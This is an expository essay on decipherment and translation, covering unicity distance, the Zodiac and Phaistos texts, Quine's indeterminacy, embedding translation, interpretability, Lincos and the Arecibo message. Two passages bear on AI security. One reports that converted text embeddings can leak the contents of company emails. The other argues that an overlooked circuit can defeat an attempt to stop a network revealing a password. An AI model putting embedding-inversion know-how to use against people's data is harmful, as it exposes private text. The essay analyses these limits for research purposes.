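In a *simple substitution cipher*, each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same other letter. There are 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on), or about 4 × 10²⁶. The entropy of a key picked at random is log₂ 26!, which is 88.4 bits. Now suppose a codebreaker tries all the keys on a message of N letters:

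- If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, so there are 2^(4.7N) possible strings of N letters.
- English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter when long-range patterns count, so about 2^(1.5N) of those strings are sensible English.
- A random string is therefore sensible with probability 2^(−3.2N), where 3.2 is the redundancy in bits per letter.
- With 2^88.4 keys, the expected number of sensible readings that are false is about 2^(88.4 − 3.2N).

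This number falls to one when 3.2N equals 88.4. The length at which that happens is the *unicity distance*:

unicity distance = key entropy / redundancy per letter = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

At 40 letters, the chance of a false reading is about 1 in 800 billion. At 20 letters, the formula predicts 22 million false readings, although many are duplicates from keys that differ only in letters the message does not use. In practice, codebreakers find that a message of 30 letters nearly always has a unique solution and that one of 20 letters often has several. The predicted length needed for a unique solution depends on the estimate of redundancy, and would be 38 letters with Shannon's earlier figure of 50%.

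The formula also explains why nobody can break a one-time pad. The key adds more uncertainty per letter than the redundancy of English can remove.

### The Zodiac killer's ciphers

A serial killer who called himself the Zodiac murdered at least five people in northern California in the late 1960s and sent four ciphers to newspapers. A married couple, Donald and Bettye Harden, solved the first, which had 408 symbols, within days. It was a *homophonic* cipher, in which common letters have several symbols each, so that no symbol stands out by its frequency. The second, with 340 symbols, went unsolved for 51 years. Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke solved it in December 2020 and describe how in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024).

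Software could easily solve imitation ciphers of the same length and type but not the real one, so the killer had probably done something else as well. Neighbouring pairs of symbols in the cipher repeated 25 times, not much more than the average of 20 when the symbols were shuffled at random, but pairs of symbols 19 places apart repeated 37 times. This suggested that the killer had also rearranged the letters of the message, so that letters next to each other in English ended up apart.

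The cipher also contains two matching shapes, like backwards Ls, made of repeated symbols. They appeared in only about one random shuffle in 237,000, and many people thought they must be connected to the encryption method. Oranchak and colleagues still know of no connection, and suggest that the shapes may be a product of multiple comparisons, since nobody had decided beforehand which features to look for.

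Sam Blake generated 655,088 possible rearrangements, and he and David Oranchak ran them through a program that Jarl Van Eycke had written. The program starts with a random key, makes small changes to it and keeps those that make the groups of letters look more like English. One rearrangement produced mostly gibberish but also "hope you are", "trying to catch me" and "the gas chamber". In this version, the reader moves one row down and two columns across for each letter, and continues from the opposite edge after reaching the side or bottom. Oranchak put the three phrases into the first nine rows as cribs. These fixed the letters for 27 of the 63 symbols, and the program filled in nearly everything else.

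The remaining rows were a partial held-out test of the solution. All 63 symbols occur in the first nine rows, so the solvers already had a value for each one. When they applied these values to the next nine rows, phrases such as "when they reach" appeared amid the garble. They then found that the killer had misplaced one symbol and left the words "life is" out of the rearrangement, and correcting for this made the rest readable. They made these corrections after seeing the text, so the test was not fully independent.

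The message also fits events outside the cipher. Seventeen days before the killer mailed it, a man claiming to be the Zodiac had phoned a television show and said he did not want to go to the gas chamber. In the message, the writer denies being the caller and claims not to be afraid of the gas chamber. The FBI independently confirmed the solution.

The cryptographer von zur Gathen, in *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*, calculated whether a false solution could read this well. He counted every choice that the method allows:

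| Choice | Bits |
|---|---|
| The letter that each of the 63 symbols stands for | 296.1 |
| How to divide the cipher into sections | 14.7 |
| How to rearrange the letters | 7.7 |
| Up to 25 misspellings, misplaced letters and other exceptions | 244.1 |
| Total | 562.6 |

Each symbol supplies about 3.7 bits of redundancy, so the unicity distance is 562.6 / 3.7, or 152 symbols. The real cipher is more than twice that long. With only the substitution in the first row, the unicity distance would be 80 symbols. Almost half of the 152 symbols comes from allowing exceptions, which suggests how much more text a decipherer needs when they are free to correct it.

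Von zur Gathen had to describe the system after the solvers had found it, but counting the systems they tried first would make little difference. Even if they had tried ten billion rearrangements, that would add only 33 bits, which raises the unicity distance by about nine symbols. The cipher was already long enough in 1969 to have a single solution, but unicity distance measures only whether a solution would be unique, not how hard it is to find.

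The killer's third cipher follows the words "My name is" and has 13 symbols. This is less than half the unicity distance for even a simple substitution in ordinary English, and names are less predictable than sentences. Oranchak and colleagues say that thousands of names and phrases fit. The fourth cipher is longer, with 32 symbols, but 29 of them are different. A solver can write almost any 32-letter sentence underneath, as long as each repeated symbol gets the same letter every time. The killer's real name may be among the proposed solutions to the third cipher, but identifying it would require other evidence, such as his worksheets.

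### The Phaistos disc

The Phaistos disc, a piece of fired clay from Bronze Age Crete, has 241 stamped signs of 45 kinds. The number of kinds suggests a syllabary. Dozens of people have announced translations, but none has persuaded specialists.

The disc has 241 signs, so it is much longer than the 13-symbol cipher. Suppose its script is a syllabary for a language with 60 syllables. Assigning a different syllable to each of the 45 distinct signs takes about 232 bits, so a unique reading requires a little under one bit of redundancy per sign. A language we knew well would easily supply this, but nobody knows which language is on the disc or how its spelling works. A reader who can choose among many languages, leave out consonants and explain odd words as unrecorded names will accept far more sequences as sensible. Each of these freedoms adds to the key or reduces the redundancy, and the unicity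 distance may easily exceed the length of the disc.

Archaeologists have also found no other text that is clearly in the same script, so a reading can't be tested on another text. A decipherer could set aside one face of the disc for testing, but would then have only half as much text for working out the signs' values.

### Criteria for accepting a decipherment

These cases suggest four criteria:

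1. The reading involves few free choices compared with the amount of text.
2. The same values make sense of texts that the decipherer did not use to find them.
3. Readers who work independently get the same result.
4. The content fits outside evidence, such as pictures, numbers or dated events.

The Royal Asiatic Society in London combined the second and third in one experiment in 1857. It gave a newly discovered inscription in Assyrian cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of ancient Iraq, to four scholars, who sent back their translations under seal. The translations largely agreed, and most doubts about the decipherment disappeared. The test works only if the translators do not share a source of error, such as a faulty dictionary.

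Robert Graysmith's solution of the 340-symbol Zodiac cipher, published in his 1986 book about the case, fails badly. It begins "Herb Caen: I give them hell too", addressing a *San Francisco Chronicle* columnist, and later includes "so stare I eat a pill". To get this text, Graysmith had to replace the symbols with letters and then rearrange the letters without a fixed rule. The letters of a paragraph of English can form an enormous number of other sensible paragraphs, and the number grows with the length of the text. More text therefore doesn't help single out the right solution, so this method has no unicity distance.

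Graysmith's solution followed no fixed rule, so one part of it could not be used to predict the next, and a second reader had no way to arrive at the same words. Graysmith said that two members of the American Cryptogram Association had verified his work, but Oranchak and colleagues found no evidence of this outside his book. FBI analysts concluded that "the solution has been forced" and that a random selection of words could be made to look as logical. The mention of people connected with the case, including a detective, is weak evidence for the solution, since someone free to choose the words will naturally choose relevant ones.

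Accepted decipherments do not meet the criteria perfectly. Linear B has loose spelling, and the 2020 Zodiac solution has misspellings and a misplaced letter. In both, far more of the text makes sense than allowing for these exceptions could explain.

### Decipherment by machine

Van Eycke's program could measure its progress because it had statistics for English. No such statistics exist for a lost language, but a related language may serve instead. Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, used *cognates*, which are words with a common origin, such as English "father" and German *Vater*. A neural network estimates which characters in one language correspond to which in the other, assuming that matching characters mostly appear in the same order. A second step pairs words across the two languages to minimise the total mismatch, without using any one known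 word too often. The network trains on these pairs, makes better estimates, and the process repeats.

The program correctly translated 67.3% of the Linear B cognates into Greek. This was the first automatic result for Linear B, but the researchers had built in the knowledge that the language was related to Greek, which Ventris had to discover. For Ugaritic, an ancient relative of Hebrew, the program beat the best earlier one by 5.5 percentage points. In a 2021 study, Luo and other colleagues worked with texts that lack clear word divisions and also tried to identify the related language. Using their measure, they identified the right relatives for Ugaritic and Gothic. They found no strong evidence of a connection between Basque and Iberian, a language of ancient Spain that nobody understands, which agrees with the view of most specialists.

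General-purpose language models have since become very good at historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer with little knowledge of codebreaking, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to break an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter had two dozen lines of numbers, letters and symbols, and the model took six hours. Church spent several evenings checking the result, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Tomokiyo said that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September 2026. The remaining ciphers tend to have less related material for a model to use.

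Church thought AI mostly contributed persistence. He said historians often set such ciphers aside because they have more important problems, so many may not have been especially hard. Most such letters are also in well-documented languages, and a solution can be checked against known people, places and dates.

Models do much worse when they have little text and no time to experiment. *Rashid* (2026) disguised real languages with ciphers to study whether a model can learn an apparently new language from a few examples. The study tested whether the model was simply undoing the cipher by asking it to identify the language and decipher the text. The model consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, although it often recognised Polish. The paper concludes that the model was almost certainly not deciphering anything in secret. It also notes that such a decipherment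 needs expertise and enough text, so the result doesn't conflict with Church's experience.

Ancient scripts remain harder to decipher. The oracle bones of Shang dynasty China, about 3,000 years old, have at least 4,500 different characters, and scholars cannot read around 3,000 of them. *Legible at Last*, a newsletter article, describes AlphaOracle, a system that draws on 73,883 rubbings of inscriptions and 23,755 scholarly studies. It examines a character's form, then the inscriptions where it occurs, then later Chinese literature, and proposes a reading along with the evidence. The script is an ancestor of modern Chinese writing, which gives decipherers something known to compare it with. But many of the unread characters occur only a few times, so several meanings may fit equally well. The evidence at least lets specialists see which choices led to a reading.

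Linear A, the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, has no such anchor. Mint reports that in June 2026 a self-taught AI engineer claimed to have deciphered it. He guessed that a word in a prayer came from a Semitic root meaning "to dwell", then used programs written by AI to test the idea on other inscriptions. He assigned values to 40 signs, compiled a list of 408 words, and concluded that the language was related to Hebrew and Aramaic. The claim is still under review.

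A list of 408 words is weaker evidence than it sounds. Semitic roots usually consist of three consonants, with vowels that change. If the script distinguishes about 12 consonants, there are only 1,728 (12³) possible three-consonant sequences, while Arabic alone has several thousand roots. A decipherer who can ignore the vowels and search the dictionaries of several Semitic languages will find a match for almost any three-syllable word. The 408 words would be stronger evidence if the engineer had fixed the sign values and the permitted sound changes beforehand, and if the same method found far fewer matches in an unrelated language such as Finnish.

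Scholars accept a meaning for one Linear A word, which reads ku-ro if its signs have the same sounds as in Linear B. It comes at the end of lists, next to a number that in several cases equals the sum of the numbers above it, so it must mean something like "total". Cyrus Gordon suggested decades ago that it was the Semitic word *kull*, "all". The sums support the meaning whatever the language was, but the resemblance to *kull* is weak evidence that the language was Semitic, because a word with only two consonants is easy to match by chance.

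## Whether a translation has one right answer

A cipher much longer than its unicity distance almost certainly has only one sensible solution. But the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that when translating an unknown language, even someone who had learned everything about how its speakers use it could write two conflicting translation manuals, and neither would be wrong.

### Radical translation

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any he knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", then says "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether people agree. He can eventually work out the word's *stimulus meaning*, which consists of the situations where speakers would agree and those where they would disagree.

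But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. If "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", people would agree in exactly the same situations. The linguist could point to the ear, then to a foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes seems to favour "rabbit", since an ear and a foot are different parts. But he also has to translate "is the same as", and if that phrase means "belongs to the same animal as", a yes fits "undetached rabbit part" just as well.

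Quine's argument has four steps:

1. The only evidence for what words mean is how people behave in situations that others can observe. Children have nothing else to learn from.
2. Conflicting translation manuals can fit all of this behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has seen yet.
3. Nothing apart from behaviour makes one meaning the right one.
4. There is therefore no fact about which manual is right.

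The rabbit example concerns single words, and "Gavagai" is still true in the same situations under both manuals. Quine later wrote, in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), that his serious and controversial thesis was about whole sentences. On this thesis, two manuals could give conflicting translations of a sentence, with the conflict offset by differences in how they translate other sentences. Critics have complained that he never worked out such a pair of manuals.

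### Objections to Quine

Dolan (1967) objected that Quine's criteria leave out much of the evidence that bears on a translation. A linguist might also learn from how children acquire the language, which mistakes adults make, or what happens in speakers' brains.

Noam Chomsky argued in the late 1960s that Quine had only described an ordinary problem in science. Every theory goes beyond its evidence, but physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem. Two theories of physics that fit every observation still disagree about what the world contains, whereas the choice between translation manuals would remain open even if we knew all the physical facts. This reply assumes that the physical facts, including those about the speaker's brain, don't settle what the speaker means. Chomsky had no reason to grant that,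 and it seems to me the weakest step in Quine's argument when it is applied to human speakers.

Gareth Evans (1975) questioned whether the rival manuals fit the behaviour. Suppose people call a rabbit a "white gavagai" only when the whole animal is white. If "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", a brown rabbit with one white foot would contain a white gavagai, and people should say so. A translator can save the manual by taking "white" to mean "part of a white animal", but people also use the word for snow and paper. Each such repair makes it harder to explain how speakers understand combinations they have never heard. Philosophers have proposed further repairs, which Williams (2008) discusses in *Gavagai again*.

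Quine also proposed a type of rival translation that Evans's objection does not rule out. Suppose "rabbit" applies to the whole universe minus one rabbit, and "white" applies to the whole universe minus one white thing. If we reinterpret every word this way, "This rabbit is white" and all other sentences are still true in exactly the usual situations.

In the 1980s, David Lewis answered that something besides behaviour helps to fix meaning. Some groupings are more natural than others because their members really are alike. Rabbits resemble each other in ways that explain a lot about them, while universes with a rabbit missing are a contrived group. For Lewis, the right interpretation is the one that best combines fitting people's behaviour with giving their words natural meanings. This gives a good reason to reject "universe with a rabbit missing" as a translation, but a weaker reason to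 reject "rabbit part", since rabbit parts are also a natural grouping to a biologist.

Millikan's account, in which a history of selection fixes meaning, has a similar problem. Whenever a call helped hunters find rabbits, it also helped them find rabbit parts.

Quine pointed out that the linguist who chooses "rabbit" assumes the speaker is "enough like us" to have a short word for whole rabbits. That assumption is reasonable for a person but much less reasonable for a whale that finds its food by echoes. In practice, though, a decipherer doesn't have to settle whether a word means rabbits or rabbit parts, because either translation would lead a hunter to the same animal.

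### The principle of charity

Donald Davidson developed Quine's thought experiment in the 1970s. He noted that what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. If a man says "Gavagai" when he sees a hare, the linguist can't tell from that utterance alone whether the word covers hares or the man mistook the hare for a rabbit.

Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, and looks for meanings that make this so. Without some such assumption, any sentence could mean anything, since the interpreter could explain any odd translation by attributing strange beliefs to the speaker. Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation might remain, but compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperature.

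Charity can mislead an interpreter when the source may not be a speaker. Suppose a box prints X or O at random every morning for ten days. A charitable interpreter assumes that it is reporting the weather and has 1,000 possible meanings for X, such as "the wind is from the west" or "it is colder than yesterday", with O as the opposite. If each description independently has a 50% chance of being true each day, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten outputs, and the chance that at least one of the 1,000 matches is about 62%. The interpreter would then read all ten outputs as true weather reports, even though the box printed them at random.

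Over the next ten days, the same reading would be right only about half the time. A held-out test therefore reveals the mistake, unless the interpreter is charitable again and decides that the meaning of X has changed.

### Symmetry

There is a mathematical version of Quine's problem that doesn't depend on any view about minds. Suppose a text in an unknown language uses *ka* and *mo* for left and right, and contains only sentences like these:

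- Ka is the opposite of mo.
- If you turn ka and then mo, you face the same way as before.
- Four turns to the ka make a full circle.

If we swap the two words throughout, every sentence stays true. More text helps with an ordinary cipher, but another million sentences of this kind would not help here.

A *symmetry* of a system is a rearrangement of its elements that preserves all the relations between them. If R is a relation and π is the rearrangement, then

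R(x, y) holds exactly when R(π(x), π(y)) holds

If a translation fits everything in the system, then so does the translation you get by first rearranging the elements with a symmetry π. A system with eight symmetries, counting the one that moves nothing, therefore has at least eight equally good translations.

A single link to something outside the system can be enough to decide between competing translations. A reader who knows that most people are right-handed would be able to infer from "Most people write with the mo hand" that *mo* means "right".

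Quine stated his thesis in similar terms, claiming that we could map the sentences of a person's language onto one another so that all the person's dispositions to speak stayed the same, even though the matched sentences were not equivalent in any plausible sense. But those dispositions include responses to the outside world, and it is far from obvious that a real language has a symmetry that preserves them. Large systems often have none. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that almost every large random network has no symmetry except the trivial one that leaves every node in place.

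### Translation without parallel texts

This gives some hope of translating a language from its internal relations alone. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) studied when it is possible in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, written with sperm whales in mind. They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences about what eats what:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
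- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

An English reader knows that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon and salmon eat herring. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it probably means "shark". A *siarc* also eats *eog*, so *eog* should be salmon, which leaves *bennog* for herring. If the sentences had described only sharks eating the other two fish, the reader could not have told which word meant salmon and which meant herring.

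The theory assumes that there is a correct translator, which Goldwasser and colleagues picture as a mermaid fluent in both English and whale. It assumes that this translator gives different texts different translations and is among the translators the method considers. It also assumes that the method has a *prior*, a model of how plausible each English sentence would be as something a whale might say, and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. The theory does not assume that whale communication is built like a human language.

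The method tries every translator and picks the one whose translations are most plausible overall. A language model could be used to estimate how plausible each translation is. GPT-3, a model from 2020, rated a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times as likely as a calf nursing from its father. A translator that confuses "mother" with "father" will produce many sentences that are grammatical but odd. A translator that always turns "reef" into "ocean basin" will eventually produce sentences that place sea turtles in the wrong part of the ocean.

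Goldwasser and colleagues proved limits on the error for two simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence states a relation between two things, as in the Welsh example. With at least 99% probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things English can name, r the number the whales can name, d the average number of relations per thing, and m the number of whale sentences. The agreement between whale and English facts, α, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Quadrupling the number of sentences would halve the second term but leave the first unchanged. The first term allows for ambiguities that no amount of text can resolve, and it shrinks when things have more relations. So a more complex language can be easier to translate, because fewer rearrangements preserve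 all its relations.

The other kind of language has no internal structure, but a fraction α of possible texts is nonsense in both languages. Each whale sentence is another chance for a wrong translator to produce nonsense. The calculation resembles the one for unicity distance. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify a translator, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and α is 10%. A translator that gets everything wrong avoids nonsense m times in a row with probability 0.9ᵐ. After about 6,600 sentences, we expect fewer than one such translator to survive. Translators that are only slightly wrong take more sentences to eliminate.

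The results cover how much data a translation needs, but not how long a computer would take to find it, which could be impractically long. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the results only on artificial languages, and one kind had just nine or ten things to name. The theory also assumes that whale communication has already been divided into signs and written down as text. When whales have a concept that English lacks, even a translator fluent in both languages may have to settle for "something about echolocation".

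The theory assumes that a correct translation exists, which Quine denied. Its method resembles Davidson's principle of charity turned into a calculation, since it picks the translator that makes the whales sound most sensible. It shares that principle's weakness, because it will also pick a best translator for meaningless clicks. Goldwasser and colleagues raise a related puzzle in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

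### Translating between text embeddings

Computer scientists have since translated without parallel texts and been able to check the answers. A *text embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use them to find relevant documents. Two networks usually give the same passage completely different lists.

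Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, described vec2vec, a method that learns to convert one network's embeddings into another's. They trained it on embeddings of a million passages from each network, with no passage common to both sets. They also trained additional networks to distinguish converted embeddings from real ones, and trained the converter to produce embeddings that those networks misclassify. With that training alone, the converter could still turn the embedding of a passage about football into that of a passage about tax, so training also requires that an embedding converted there and back ends up where it started, and that conversion preserves the distances between embeddings.

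To test a conversion, Jha and colleagues checked whether the nearest real embedding in the other network belonged to the same passage. This table gives the range across pairs of networks built on different base models:

| Test material | Passages to choose from | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
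| Questions and answers, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

CLIP is a network trained on both images and text. Some pairs of networks in the study shared a base model, and their embeddings matched at least 99% of the time in the first test without any conversion, so the main evidence for the method comes from the pairs in the table.

Jha and colleagues also measured *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Converted embeddings reached 0.92 on the questions and answers. But high similarity doesn't guarantee correct matches. One pair of networks averaged 0.82 on medical records and matched only 1% of them correctly, probably because the second network gives all medical records fairly similar embeddings.

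The method needs a lot of data. For one pair of networks, 92% of matches were correct with a million embeddings from one of the networks, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. Someone without known correct matches to check against would need another way to identify the best run.

The conversions kept some of the meaning. Jha and colleagues converted embeddings of 50 company emails and used existing software to turn them back into rough text. For some pairs of networks, a language model judged that this text revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails. Someone who obtains only a company's embeddings may therefore be able to learn some of what the original text said.

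Jha and colleagues took their results as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they grow. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share structure but calls the "Platonic" interpretation unmotivated. The text networks all learned from human writing, which would explain much of the resemblance. Shared input may also explain similarities in brain activity between people who look at the same kinds of picture. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that rotations could translate embeddings of one person's brain activity into another's, again without paired examples.

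*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that two networks of a certain type will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if they learn from pairs of observations that relate the same states of the world. The theorem does not determine the rotation, but the vec2vec results suggest that it can often be found, because real collections of text are lopsided enough that few wrong rotations fit. Those results are weak evidence about whales, whose calls may have much less in common with English than one network's embeddings have with another's.

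### Rival explanations of a small network

A researcher studying a neural network has far more evidence than Quine's linguist because she can read and change every number inside it, but she may still find many explanations that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively.

One network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computed XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The question was which method the network used, and where.

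The researchers looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 altogether.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible methods for computing XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like the steps of each. To test a match, they changed the neurons' values and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. They found perfect matches for both methods, 159 in total, so experiments on the inside of the network had not singled out one explanation either.

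Larger networks generally had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count the same method in two places as two conflicting explanations, and many circuits may differ by only a connection or two. But the two methods for XOR do conflict, and one such case shows that the tests don't guarantee a unique answer.

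It was less clear whether this would happen in real language models, and three studies from 2026 had mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits that did the same job in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* also found rival circuits, but they were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested groups of neurons in three model families and found that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

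One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do and helps people change it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and they choose whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues adopt a version of this view in their paper on dead salmon and random networks, where they treat an explanation as a simpler model that answers chosen questions about the network. In their view, no single explanation is correct for every purpose, but once researchers fix the questions, the kinds of explanation they will accept and how they measure errors, there may be one best answer, apart from harmless symmetries such as rotation.

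I think this reply works when the rival explanations agree about everything a user might want to do, but often they don't. Suppose a network has two circuits that can each make it reveal a password, and an engineer knows about only one. Her explanation may predict the network's normal behaviour perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that disabling that circuit will stop the network from revealing the password. She could discover the error by disabling the circuit, but only if she thought to include that test.

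## Messages written for a reader who shares no language

Someone who writes to another planet has a reason to make the code easy to work out and can choose every sign with that in mind, unlike the clerks who wrote Linear B, who had no reason to help an outsider read it. But the writer can't point at anything or answer questions, so the reader has to learn the code from the message alone. The writer can help by starting with something the reader probably knows and then adding one new sign at a time.

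### Lincos

*Lincos* (1960), by the Utrecht mathematician Hans Freudenthal, sets out a whole language for a reader who shares no language with the sender. The name is short for *lingua cosmica*. Its words are radio signals of different lengths and wavelengths, and pauses serve as punctuation, with longer pauses between larger parts. At first, a number is a row of pulses, so three pulses mean three.

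In *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980), Freudenthal explained why the order of the lessons matters. Suppose the first message is four pulses, the unknown word POF, two pulses, the unknown word RIK, and six pulses. POF seems to mean "plus" and RIK "equals", but POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", since four equals two subtracted from six. More sums would not help, because whenever a + b = c, a = c − b too, so both readings fit every sentence, as they did with *ka* and *mo*.

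Freudenthal's solution to the lack of a shared language was to put only one unknown word in each sentence. If the sender first transmits "four pulses, RIK, four pulses" and many lines like it, the reader can learn that RIK means "equals" and then use it to work out "plus". But "four RIK four" would also be true if RIK meant "is at least", and the reader's only evidence against this is that sentences like "seven RIK four" never appear.

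Bruno Bassi, in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* (1992), went through the book and decoded sample lines. These are some of them, with ordinary symbols and made-up words in place of the radio signals:

| Lincos | Reading | What helps the reader |
|---|---|---|
| · · · · · > · · · | Five is greater than three | In many such lines, the larger number always comes first |
| · · · · = 100 | 100 is the binary numeral for four | The other numbers get numerals in the same way |
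| 4 + a > 2 + a | This holds for any number a | Earlier lines had 3, 13 and 1 in place of a |
| ?x x + 2 = 7 | Which x makes x + 2 equal 7? | The next line gives x = 5 |
| Dur ——— = Sec 3 | This pulse lasts three seconds | The number is always proportional to the length of the pulse |
| Ha Inq Hb ?x 2x = 5 | Ha asks Hb which x makes 2x equal 5 | Hb then gives Ha the answer, 5/2 |

The sender teaches logic after arithmetic and before time. To teach "implies", the sender transmits pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first, with the new word between them. To teach "and so on", the sender uses fractions whose digits repeat forever.

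The last line in the table belongs to the chapter on behaviour. Lincos has no words for bodies or places at this stage, so the characters can only talk, and only about mathematics. In one scene, Ha asks Hb which x makes 4x equal 10. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha responds with a new word, "Mal". When Hb eventually answers 5/2, Ha responds with "Ben". Since 10/4 is also correct, "Mal" can't mean "false". Ha disapproves because Hb didn't simplify the fraction, so "Mal" must mean something like "bad" and "Ben" something like "good".

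Freudenthal used such scenes to build up words for knowing, wishing, promising and being polite. In one, a character asks another to forget something he has overheard. Freudenthal introduced space later, making the distance between two characters proportional to the delay before one receives the other's message. A formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits lets the reader work out the human unit of length.

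A reader must be able to count to follow the arithmetic, but following the play takes much more. Bassi pointed out that the reader must use context and unstated assumptions in conversation much as people do, and must realise that the events are fictional. A reader with no tradition of storytelling might mistake Ha and Hb for two machines checking each other's sums, and "Mal" for an error code. Freudenthal openly assumed that his readers would have minds like ours.

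### The Arecibo message

In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a much shorter message towards a distant star cluster. It was 1,679 bits long and didn't try to teach the reader a language. According to *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011), the transmitter sent ten bits a second by switching between two frequencies, so the message took just under three minutes.

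The designers' main clue was the number of bits. Apart from 1 × 1,679, the only way to write 1,679 as a product of two whole numbers is 23 × 73. This suggests a rectangle, and therefore a picture. A 15-bit message, 111010010010010, works in the same way because 15 is 3 × 5:

| Rows of three | Rows of five |
|---|---|
| 111 | 11101 |
| 010 | 00100 |
| 010 | 10010 |
| 010 | |
| 010 | |

The ones form a T in rows of three but no obvious shape in rows of five. The reader of the Arecibo message likewise has to try rows of 23 and rows of 73 and see that 23 gives the more orderly result. Someone who fills each row from right to left will get a mirror image, and the message's length of 1,679 bits doesn't show which version is right. A reader who finds the T still can't tell from its shape whether it represents a letter, a hammer or a table.

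Parts of the Arecibo picture let the reader check a guess. The top rows contain the numbers from one to ten in binary, followed by 1, 6, 7, 8 and 15. A chemist might recognise these as the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus. Below them are groups of five numbers, such as 7, 5, 0, 1, 0. If each group counts atoms of the five elements in the same order, this one has seven hydrogen atoms, five carbon and one oxygen, which matches the sugar in a strand of DNA. The other groups match other parts of DNA, so the reader can use them to check a guess based on the first group.

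The drawings are harder to check. One shows a person beside a number that gives the person's height as 14 wavelengths of the radio signal, or about 176 cm. The reader can measure the wavelength, but has to guess that the number is a height and that the blob next to it is a living thing. An earlier design by Bernard Oliver, a 1,271-bit picture of 31 × 41, had the same problem. *Communications Extraterrestrial Intelligence* describes it and assumes that all higher forms of life have sight or an equivalent. But even a reader that can see may not represent solid bodies by their outlines, as humans do.

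### Finding the layout by complexity

The clue from the prime numbers also works only if the reader receives exactly 1,679 bits. Missing the last bit leaves 1,678, which factors only as 2 × 839, while including one extra bit of noise gives 1,680, which can be written as a product of two numbers in 20 ways.

In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that doesn't need this clue. It arranges the bits in rows of every possible width, leaving out up to 1% of the bits if they don't fit. It then estimates each layout's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would print it) and looks for widths where the estimate drops sharply. In the small example, the T is simpler to describe because its rows of three contain only two different patterns, while the rows of five contain three.

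Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Zenil and colleagues estimated it by cutting each layout into patches of 4 × 4 bits and looking up each patch in a catalogue of outputs from over five trillion tiny programs. A patch counts as simple if many programs produce it. They also tried ordinary compression and entropy, which were generally less reliable.

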